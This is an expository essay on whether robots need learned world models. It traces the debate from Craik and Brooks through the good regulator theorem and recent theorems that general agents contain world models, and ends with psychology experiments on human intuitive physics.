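# Whether Robots Need Learned Models of Physics: World Models, Intuitive Physics and the Evidence

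## What a world model is and what the dispute is about

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a world model is anything that predicts how the state of an environment will change, given what an agent does. A chess program has a perfect one, because the rules determine what the board looks like after any move. A robot in a kitchen has no such rules to work from. Whether a pan slides, tips or stays put depends on its weight, the surface under it and the push, and the robot can observe only some of that. Its builders can write the mechanics down as equations, or train a neural network on data to predict the results. They can also leave out prediction and train the robot to turn camera images directly into motor commands.

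Robots of all these kinds already work, so nobody disputes that a robot can get things done without a learned model. The dispute is about unfamiliar situations, such as a floor more slippery than any in training or a box with all its weight at one end. Some researchers hold that a robot can handle these only if it has a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Others hold that a direct mapping from perception to action is enough if the training was varied enough. The two best-known statements of the argument date from 1943 and around 1990.

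### States, actions, policies and models

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each moment the environment is in some state, s. For a box on a floor, the state includes the box's position, speed and weight, and the grip of the floor. The transition function, written P(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. This function is a property of the environment, and a world model is an approximation of it. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations and a goal into actions.

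Robots rarely observe the whole state. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) therefore has the policy choose actions based on the history of observations and actions so far. This history is useful even when the physical state is fully visible, because past transitions help to identify how the environment behaves. For example, a camera can show where a box is, but the robot has to push the box to find out how slippery the floor is.

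Policies and world models are close relatives mathematically. Zhu takes the joint probability of the next action a and the next observation o', given the history h and the goal g, and splits it in two ways:

p(o', a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) · p(o' | h, a, g)

p(o', a | h, g) = p(o' | h, g) · p(a | h, o', g)

In the upper line, a policy π picks the action and a world model predicts its result. In the lower line, a model predicts what will happen next without knowing the action, and an "inverse dynamics" model then infers which action would produce that outcome. Much of modern robot learning involves choosing which of these four factors to train. The algebra allows the dynamics to change while the policy stays the same, so it does not show that a policy that acts well in one setting contains the matching predictor. The next section covers several theorems on whether a policy that is competent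 across many goals must contain one.

An agent is model-based if it has or learns a predictive model and uses it to compare possible actions or to generate practice. It is model-free if it learns a policy, or estimates of how good its options are, directly from experience. The term "model-free" misleads people because it describes the learning algorithm, not the source of the experience. Many model-free agents get all their practice inside a physics simulator, which is a world model that engineers wrote by hand.

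### Other things that go by the same name

The term now covers much more than this. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*. *What Comes After ChatGPT* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) discusses the company's Marble system, which turns text or images into 3D scenes that a user can explore. It also names physics as something that current world models lack. Other companies use the term for video generators, or for game scenery that adapts as a character moves through it. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, uses it more narrowly, for a model that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026).

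Here "world model" has LeCun's sense, whether the model predicts pixels, a few physical quantities, or a latent state, meaning a compressed internal description of the scene. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. It requires a world model to predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, so generating plausible video is not enough. For example, a network that generates a believable clip of a shoved box sliding to a stop is a world model of the box only if it makes the box slide farther when the shove is harder.

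Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, finds a further ambiguity within the robotics literature. Some researchers use "world model" to mean an explicit model, a separate component that can be queried for predictions. Others include implicit models, where the predictive knowledge is in the policy's weights and there is no separate component to query. Much of the dispute depends on this difference.

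### A box that has to slide 0.3 metres

A robot arm shoves a box along a flat floor and lets go. The box should come to rest 0.3 m further on. Friction brakes it at a rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between box and floor and g is 9.81 m/s². The box stops when friction has used up its kinetic energy, so ½mv² = μmgd. The mass m drops out, and the sliding distance is

d = v²/(2μg).

With μ = 0.3, the speed that gives 0.3 m is about 1.33 m/s.

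A robot could practise on this floor until it had memorised 1.33 m/s, and it would then make no errors there. If someone waxed the floor and the coefficient of friction μ fell to 0.1, the same shove would send the box 0.9 m, three times too far, because distance is inversely proportional to friction. On a table 0.6 m long, the box would fall off.

A robot that estimates friction does better. It nudges the box at 0.5 m/s and measures a slide of about 0.127 m. Rearranging the formula gives a friction coefficient of μ = v²/(2gd), or about 0.1. The robot then uses that value to solve for the speed that produces a 0.3 m slide, which is about 0.77 m/s. This robot has an explicit, one-line world model and uses it while acting.

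Another, less obvious design never calculates friction. Distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot can find the right speed by multiplying the nudge speed by the square root of the wanted distance over the nudge distance. This gives 0.5 × √(0.3/0.127), again about 0.77 m/s. A neural network could learn this rule from practice on many floors, as a direct mapping from how far the nudge moved the box to how hard to shove it, and it would be right on floors it had never touched. People who agree on every detail of this robot can still disagree about whether it contains a world model. It has no part that can predict how far the box would go at 1 m/s, but its rule works only because the square law is built into it, and that law is a fact about how boxes respond to shoves.

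### Craik: a small-scale model in the head

The philosopher and psychologist Kenneth Craik made the classic case for models in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He considered prediction one of the most fundamental properties of thought and divided it into three steps. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into the world, for instance by building a bridge to a design. The model in the person's head only has to work like the bridge.

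For Craik, a model is any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, and it need not look like that process. His favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies into one that rises and falls as the tide does. Models make testing more economical, which is why shipbuilders tested a model of the Queen Mary in a tank instead of a full-size liner. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can likewise try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise.

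The estimating robot follows each step of this description. It turns a nudge into a number, uses the number to calculate a speed, and turns the speed into a shove. Craik offered the idea as a hypothesis, admitted that a mind might not function only in this way, and called the anatomical evidence "scanty". He also warned that any model differs from the thing it models and so must break down somewhere. The sliding formula, for example, fails when there is a wet patch, because it assumes that μ is the same all the way along.

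### Brooks: the world as its own model

By the 1980s, robot builders had tried something like Craik's recipe, with poor results. The standard robot sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned in the model, and then moved. A US military project for a self-driving land vehicle began this way, but its programs could not recover accurate three-dimensional models of the road ahead from camera images. Two teams then abandoned the model and got vehicles to drive with systems that found the road region in the image and steered to stay on it.

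Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a general principle from that sort of experience. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so the trick is to sense it "appropriately and often enough". *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) dropped the division between a central reasoning system and the peripheral parts that serve it, and reported a series of mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices.

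The mechanisms were simple. A robot named Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, which weakened with the square of the distance, and moved in the direction of the forces' sum. A second layer on top of this one made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that avoided obstacles and chased moving things, ran a three-layer program that fitted on a single chip of 256 logic gates. Herbert, which collected soda cans, kept no memory longer than three seconds. Its arm started to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke a light beam between the fingers, so a person could hand it a can. Herbert did not plan paths or build maps, though observers tended to think it did.

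Brooks's robots can solve the box problem by keeping a hand on the box, watching it and stopping at the mark. This works on wood, wax or carpet without any estimate of friction, and the same approach covers much of what robots do. It depends on errors being small and correctable by the time the next sensor reading arrives; in most of Brooks's machines the control clock ticked every 0.04 seconds. Once a robot releases the box, it can't correct the box's path, though it can walk over and push again unless the box has gone off the table. So the case for prediction is strongest where an action commits the robot to an outcome that it cannot correct afterwards, and weakest in slow, continuous contact with good sensing.

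Craik's and Brooks's positions are also closer than their slogans suggest. Brooks denied that he wanted no representation at all. His programme ruled out a central, general-purpose model through which everything must pass, but individual layers could still hold partial models of whatever they needed. Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in the same laboratory, made a map of landmarks out of small linked computing elements, used it to find routes, and compared its predictions with its landmark detector's output. No central program read the map, but it had the same relation-structure as the rooms it represented, which makes it a model by Craik's definition.

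### Three questions

"Do robots need world models?" is really three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

- **Training.** Does anyone need a model of the world in order to produce a good policy?
- **Run time.** Does the robot need to consult a model while it is acting?
- **Contents.** Does a competent policy contain a model anyway, though nobody built one in?

If the scaling robot learned its rule in a simulator with ten thousand different floors, it needed a model in training but uses none at run time. Whether it contains a model depends on how much predictive knowledge counts as one.

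Using a world model to train a robot brings its own risk. Stanford HAI's policy commentary *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* gives the example of a simulator that underestimates how slippery roads get in rain. A self-driving car trained in it learns to drive too fast in the wet, and still passes its tests if the testers use the same simulator.

The run-time question is about planning. In model predictive control, a standard method, the robot predicts the outcomes of several sequences of actions, carries out the first step of the best one, observes again and replans. LeCun's proposed design, covered in a later section, relies on this kind of prediction. The alternative is to use the model's predictions during training. Zhu describes policies trained inside a learned model until their weights produce good choices, so the robot can then act without solving a planning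 problem each time.

Most of the present argument is about two kinds of robot policy. One is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network pretrained on images and text and then trained on robot demonstrations to output actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a system that wrote robot actions as text tokens. In its basic form, a VLA learns to predict actions but not their effects.

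A world action model (WAM) starts from a video-prediction model and learns to predict both future video and the actions that go with it. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) distinguishes four ways to combine these predictions, ranging from generating the future outright to predicting it only as an extra training task.

WAMs differ in whether they predict the future at run time, so the contrast between VLAs and WAMs is not simply between having no model and having one. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) distinguishes three roles for predicted video: a visual plan that comes before the action, something the network learns jointly with the action, or only a training signal. According to *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), DreamZero and LingBot-VA predict video while the robot is moving, whereas Fast-WAM predicts it only in training and then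 outputs actions alone. If a robot of the Fast-WAM type beats a VLA, that is evidence that prediction helps in training, but not that a robot should predict the future before it moves.

Much of the apparent disagreement is between claims about using a world model at run time and claims about using one in training. Hou and colleagues write that purely reactive vision-language-action models (VLAs) struggle with long tasks and compounding errors, and they report a growing view that these models lack explicit predictive structure. The uses they list for such structure include planning at run time and generating extra training data. Brooks objected to a central model at run time, so his argument does not apply to a simulator used only in training. Zhu suggests that the benefit of world modelling may come from the representations a network acquires in training, which is compatible with Brooks's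 objection.

Whether a policy contains a world model is the hardest question to answer, because the answer depends on the definition. If any predictive regularity counts, even the memorising robot has a world model, because it has learned that 1.33 m/s gives 0.3 m on its own floor. If only a component that answers queries counts, the scaling robot has none, although it succeeds on every floor. A useful standard lies between the two, and it probably has to specify the changes in the world under which the policy's knowledge still holds. Each question also needs its own kind of experiment. Switching off video prediction in a finished WAM tests whether prediction matters at run time, and training the same network with and without the prediction objective tests whether it matters during training. To find out what a policy contains, researchers have to look inside it or infer from its behaviour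 what it must have learned.

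## Whether a generally competent agent must contain a model

Craik offered his small-scale model as a hypothesis, and Brooks answered with working robots, but neither had a proof. Since 1970 several researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. They assume only that an agent performs well, however it was built or trained, and derive what it must contain. Such a result would apply to any competent robot, whether a VLA, a WAM or something nobody has built yet. It would bear directly on the question about contents, but only indirectly on the questions about training and run time.

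### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to show that model-making is required, not optional, came from cybernetics, the post-war study of control in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. People still cite the title as the paper's result, although the two differ.

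Conant and Ashby considered a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's flight is part of the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from the system's states to responses, so it always responds to the same state in the same way.

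The proof starts with a regulator that, in one particular state, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall makes the outcomes more lopsided and lowers their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome from each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can use just one of them.

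Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes that a good regulator does not need to act randomly. They called such a regulator a model because its actions are a mapping of the system's states, but a mapping can be almost anything. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that a regulator that merely copies its input qualifies. A constant is also a mapping. If keeping a valve shut gives the same outcome whatever the system does, then "always shut" is optimal, and it counts as a model of the system even though it holds no information about it. Wentworth also objected that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

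Measuring success by low entropy can also favour a regulator that does nothing. In the discussion of Wentworth's post on the Alignment Forum, one reader imagined streets that tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clear it succeeds only on some days, while one that does nothing gets the same filthy streets every day, so its outcomes have lower entropy and it counts as the "good regulator". Wentworth replied that one can always define an outcome variable whose entropy falls as the result gets better, but conceded that the 1970 proof does not work with that construction.

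Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator, but their proof covers only the simplest ones. They noted that an equally successful regulator might not be a model, and called such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

Wentworth's repair is more useful than the original because it identifies what would force an agent to keep a model. Imagine a warehouse robot that handles a box in the morning and learns only in the afternoon what to do with it. The robot should store as little information as possible, but it must still choose the best action in the afternoon. If the possible instructions are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the box would call for different actions under at least one of them, the robot has to store exactly its probability distribution over the box's possible states, though it can use any encoding. The later theorems also depend on the agent facing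 varied goals.

The internal model principle in control engineering, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is a stricter relative of the good regulator theorem. Under strong assumptions, a controller that holds a quantity exactly at its target against a known type of disturbance, even when the machine's own parameters drift a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, a robot arm might have to hold a tray level while someone puts an unknown weight on it. If the motor pushes back in proportion to the error, the tray always sags slightly, because zero error would mean zero push. An integrator, a component that adds up the error over time, removes the sag because its push grows until the error is gone and then stays constant. With no input, an integrator puts out a constant signal, which matches the constant disturbance from the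 weight. If the tray instead rocks at a steady rhythm, the controller needs an oscillator with the same rhythm. The model can be tiny, since the integrator models the weight only as something that does not change.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both results define "internal model" so permissively that the term covers systems which use no internal model at all. On this view, the results are no evidence that models are necessary. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept a permissive definition. They prove that whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of good states, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change with sensor input. The interpretation comes from the observer, another observer might choose a different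 one, and the model may be trivial. The theorem therefore covers simple robots of the kind Brooks built, and having a model in this sense does not distinguish one robot from another.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind avoided the problem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) by requiring a model whose contents match the world. They asked whether an agent that copes with changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Unlike a model of correlations alone, a causal model also covers interventions. It can represent that wet floors and raincoats go together because rain brings both, and that handing out raincoats on a dry day does not wet the floor.

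The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot must pick one of two gaits before it sees the floor, one for dry floors and one for wet, and the floor is wet on 20% of days. The dry gait is normally the better choice. Now someone announces that they will hose the floor down with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The floor is then wet with probability q + 0.2(1 − q), which reaches one half at q = 0.375. A robot that always chooses the better gait switches exactly there, so an outsider who sees only the switching point can calculate the 20%. By also changing the rain or the raincoats and checking which of them moves the switching point, the outsider can find out which variables cause the floor to be wet.

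Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this type, the agent's choices under every such change determine the whole causal structure behind its payoff, including all the probabilities and the relations between variables the agent never observes. If the agent falls slightly short of the best choice, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to choose well under all these changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment, so good decisions require knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

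The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under every "local" intervention (a change to one variable that does not depend on the others), on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of these changes. At least one change must alter the best decision. The agent is told which change has happened, as the robot was told about the hose. The theorem therefore also covers agents that adapt without being told, because they could be told and ignore the information. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the payoff varies but never its average.

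The theorem's most important restriction for robots is that the agent's decision must not influence the environment that determines its payoff. Choosing a gait meets this condition because it does not change how wet the floor is, but the theorem does not cover shoving a box, because that moves the box. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like the box, because the assumption mostly serves to simplify the proofs.

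### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The next theorem does let the agent act on the world. The box-shoving robot that scales its nudge illustrates the idea. It has no part that makes predictions, but an outsider could find out how far a box shoved at 1 m/s would go by requesting longer and longer slides until the robot shoves at exactly that speed. On the waxed floor, this happens when the requested slide is about 0.51 m, which is the correct distance. The outsider has reversed the process of planning, which produces behaviour from a model and a goal, by using the behaviour and the goal to recover the model.

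Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) generalized this in *General agents contain world models*. They assume a fully observed environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The environment is also "communicating", meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input.

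A simple goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be joined in a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in it is the depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The failure rate δ measures competence relative to the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 90% of the best possible agent's chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 10% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 9% of the time.

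Suppose the outsider wants to know P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The outsider gives the agent a goal about t attempts at this transition, which the agent can meet in two ways. It can open with one particular action and then have the transition succeed at most k times, or open with a different action and then have it succeed more than k times. The agent can always return to s for the next attempt because the environment is communicating, and every attempt succeeds with probability P regardless of the agent's skill. The number of successes therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in t tosses of a biased coin, and the agent's opening action is a bet on whether that number will exceed k.

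The outsider repeats the question with k rising from 0 to t. It needs to see only the agent's opening moves, so the agent never has to carry out the goals. Suppose P is 0.3 and there are ten attempts. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so an optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 2 and on "at most k" from k = 3. Subtracting a half from this switching point of 3 and dividing by the number of attempts gives an estimate for P of 0.25. With 1,000 attempts, the switch would come at about 300 and the estimate would be almost exact.

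An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.1 it still has to switch at 3, because taking the worse bet at k = 2 or k = 3 would lower its chance of success too much. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could range from 0.15 to 0.35.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one to return to s and take the action and one for the result, and the opening move adds one more. Depth n thus allows (n − 1)/2 attempts. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

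|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 the bound works out as follows.

| Depth n | Attempts | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

At depth 11 and δ = 0.1, the true value could lie anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.74, so the model is very imprecise. Reducing the error to 0.01 at the same failure rate would require a depth of more than 5,500. But for any δ below 1, the model becomes as accurate as one likes if the goals are long enough, even when the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

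The error bound can be too loose for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. So the policy need not distinguish a grip that slips once in a hundred lifts from one that never slips.

Agents with only immediate goals need no model of this kind. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next step. Such an agent needs to know only the best action for each goal, not how likely that action is to work. In a world where every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal and the outsider could learn nothing from the agent's choices. The outsider cannot rule out such a world. The outsider could learn more in the box example because the slides were certain and obviously depended on the shove. If the box had stopped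 at the mark only some of the time, the outsider could not have learned how often from the robot's choice of speed.

An optimal policy for a single goal also reveals little about the environment, even over a long horizon. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas the full transition function can have 1,900 independent probabilities. A robot that does one job perfectly may therefore contain very little information about its world.

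Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated world of that size, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of randomly chosen actions, with ten agents for each amount, and used a simplified version of the method to extract a model from each agent's choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error only to 0.031.

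Every one of these agents failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, yet the extraction still worked. The paper concludes that low average regret may be enough, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible agent. But the agents were model-based. Each learned a table of transition probabilities and planned with it, though the extraction method had no access to the table. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that an agent has. It could not test whether a network trained without a model would also contain one.

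### Agents that gamble and worlds they cannot see

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that suit robots least, a deterministic policy and a fully visible state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) starts by allowing policies that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always gets at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit the model can still be recovered, but less precisely. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

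Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough. The outsider can ask whether the agent would rather get one success or s failures in a row. If P = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (0.24). From those two answers, the outsider can infer that P is between 0.276 and 0.318.

Cifuentes proves that the same result holds when the agent gets only partial observations, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the either-or goals do not require skillful movement. An agent that wanders at random in a finite, communicating world will eventually make all its attempts, so only its initial choice between the two options matters, and choosing well requires the transition probability. Cifuentes acknowledges that this setup is artificial. The goals refer to true states, so the agent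 may achieve one without being able to tell. Random wandering is optimal only because there is no penalty for taking a long time, and adding one might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looked alike could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers an agent that bets on what it will observe after a given sequence of actions, which is closer to a robot's position. In general, betting well does not determine the hidden transition function, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. But it does require the agent to remember differences that affect what it will observe. Suppose two boxes look identical, but one tips over 80% of the time when a robot lifts it and the other 20%, and nudging them reveals which is which. A policy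 that remembers the two nudges as the same must bet the same way on both boxes and will be right half the time on average, compared with 80% for a policy that remembers them as different.

Nayebi's results assume only low average regret, which is more realistic than success on every goal. But in the fully observed version, the tests give equal weight to every conceivable transition, and in a world with 20 states the average transition has a probability of 0.05. An agent that always bet that a transition would happen rarely would be wrong only about 5% of the time while holding no information about any particular transition, and it would be wrong even less often in a larger world. Low average regret is therefore good evidence of a model only if the tests concentrate on the transitions that matter. Nayebi makes the related point that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states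 that its goals never test.

### What follows for robots

These theorems establish that the policy contains information about the environment. Richens and colleagues state that the theorems prove nothing about whether or how the agent uses this information, for planning or anything else. To extract the model, an outsider asks the agent a long series of hypothetical questions and does some arithmetic on the answers, and nothing suggests that the agent does that arithmetic. A giant table of correct moves, compiled by somebody else, would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would.

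The theorem also does not imply that engineers should build a separate model. Richens and colleagues write that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that their result removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The second claim goes too far. If every general agent contains a model, then any model-free method that produces a general agent also produces a model, and that might be a more efficient way to get one. The theorem does rule out general competence in a world whose regularities are too hard to learn. An engineer who chose model-free training to avoid that difficulty would still face it, because the policy would have to learn the same regularities.

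None of these works shows a real robot that meets the competence condition, and it is hard to see how one could. A dropped glass stays broken, so a kitchen is not a communicating environment. A camera does not show weight or friction, floors wear, and positions vary continuously. The robot would also have to handle long goals, since the error bounds only become useful at around a hundred sub-goals in sequence. Robots with narrower competence presumably have more partial models, but the theorems do not determine how partial any given robot's model is. They are more informative in the other direction, since they imply that a robot whose policy lacks some information about the world must do badly on some goals.

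The 2025 theorem is about pursuing new goals in a familiar environment, not old goals in an unfamiliar one. Richens and colleagues argue that new environments demand strictly more knowledge, because the agent must know what causes what. Suppose that the temperature of a room and the stiffness of a robot's rubber fingertips vary together. To plan for any goal in that room, the robot needs only to predict the two jointly, whichever causes the other. Once someone fits stiffer fingertips, the robot also needs to know that the change will not make the room colder.

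Neither of the two main theorems fully covers the unfamiliar situations in dispute, such as a newly waxed floor. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers changed environments, but only for decisions that don't affect the environment. The 2025 theorem covers agents that act on their environment, but it assumes that the environment's transition probabilities never change. Nayebi's result on memory comes closest, because slipperiness can count as a hidden state that a nudge reveals. But it assumes that the robot does well on a mix of floors that includes slippery ones. It shows that a robot that copes with both kinds of floor must register in memory which kind it is on, but not whether training on dry floors alone could produce such a robot.

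## How people predict physical events

The theorems in the last section concern idealised agents, but real people handle unfamiliar physical situations every day. Someone who has never seen a particular pile of dishes can still tell whether it is about to topple. The run-time question applies here too, because psychologists disagree about how people do this. One explanation is that the brain runs a quick, rough simulation of the pile. Another is that people have learned rules of thumb, such as "tall piles fall", and apply them directly to what they see.

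### Block towers and noisy simulation

*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) gave the simulation account its current form by turning Craik's idea of a small-scale model into a testable hypothesis. It compared the mind to a physics engine, the software that computes how objects move in video games. A physics engine starts from a description of a scene, including each object's shape, weight, position and speed. It applies an update rule to compute the scene a fraction of a second later, then applies the rule again to each new result.

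People cannot see exactly where each block in a pile is, so Battaglia and colleagues built uncertainty into their model of human judgment, the "intuitive physics engine". It simulates the scene several times, each time from slightly different positions and with a small random push. The average over the runs is the model's judgment.

Suppose a block 10 cm wide sits on a shelf with its centre 1 cm inside the edge. Under exact physics, the block stays. An observer whose estimate of the block's position has a standard deviation of 2 cm will imagine the centre beyond the edge in about 31% of mental simulations. If a tower has three joints this close to failing, and the risks are independent, something gives way in about 67% of simulations, so the observer expects a stable tower to fall.

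In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely 60 ten-block towers were to fall, six times each. The noisy simulation's predictions correlated 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for an exact simulation. The noisy simulation fit best when its position error was 20% of a block's shorter side. One delicately balanced tower stood up in the exact simulation but ranked among the least stable in both the noisy simulation and people's ratings. People were right about only 66% of the towers, so the noisy simulation reproduced their mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

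A rule fitted to one task could also match people's judgments on that task, so Battaglia and colleagues tested the same physics engine on other tasks. Ten people judged which way towers would fall, and their average answer was within 45° of the model's for 89% of towers. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, the correlation was 0.80 for a model that took account of weight and 0.63 for one that ignored it. In the hardest task, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off. The model's correlation with people was 0.89, and it dropped to 0.68 if the model left out the raised obstacles that some tables had along their edges. Rules based on features such as the height and position of the blocks did worse throughout.

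People did not improve with practice, and a separate group who never saw the outcomes gave nearly the same ratings, so participants had not learned the answers during the experiment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in each person's ratings that a judgment uses only three to seven simulated runs.

Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, developed the comparison with video games. A game has to compute its physics fast enough to keep up with the player, and small inaccuracies don't matter, so programmers take shortcuts. They stop simulating motionless objects until something hits them, and they treat complicated shapes as simple ones. Ullman and colleagues suggest that the mind may use similar shortcuts. If so, people should make the kinds of mistakes that such shortcuts produce.

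### Mistakes that a simulator should not make

Some human mistakes are systematic. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green (1980) showed people drawings of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The ball goes straight because nothing pushes it sideways any more, but many people drew a path that kept curving. A noisy simulator that followed Newton's laws would scatter its answers around the straight line instead of bending them all the same way.

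Battaglia and colleagues point out that most participants in such studies gave the correct answer. Accuracy also depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* (2018), Smith, Battaglia and Vul asked people where the weight on a pendulum would go if someone cut the string in mid-swing. Many drew paths that were not even roughly the right shape. People were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight.

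In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) take such differences as evidence that people use separate mechanisms for separate tasks. That seems right at least for the pendulum. An explicit world model, which any part of the system can query, should give the same path for drawing as for catching. Some of what people know about motion seems to be implicit, meaning they can use it for certain actions but not for other purposes.

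Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, tested the simulation account on towers like those used in the experiments that had supported it. They reasoned that any simulator must keep track of every object, move all the objects forward in time together, and give consistent probabilities. Their experiments suggested that people do none of these reliably.

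In the first experiment, 100 people saw a tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, and picked the one that could have come from it. In the wrong pictures, blocks were missing, added, recoloured or the wrong shape. People chose correctly on an average of 6.33 of 14 trials, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. When the wrong pictures were missing three blocks, people were right only about 70% of the time, even though the original tower stayed on the screen. A simulation might predict how a tower collapses without representing colour, but not if it leaves out three of the blocks.

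In the second experiment, 60 people watched the first two seconds of scenes in which a red object and a blue one each went through its own chain of events, such as two balls rolling down separate ramps. They then predicted which would reach the ground first. They were right on an average of 4.77 of 12 scenes, fewer than the 6 expected from guessing. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues had deliberately made the slower finisher look as if it was ahead, so the result is weak evidence of how often people make such mistakes. But a simulator that ran both objects on the same clock would not pick one just because it was ahead after two seconds.

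In the last experiment, people watched a video of a cannonball flying towards a pink sphere that was falling near a hole in some grass. The video stopped before the two met. On average, people gave a 37% chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, but a 45% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because every case of the second is also a case of the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Anyone who estimated both chances by counting outcomes in the same simulated runs could not make it.

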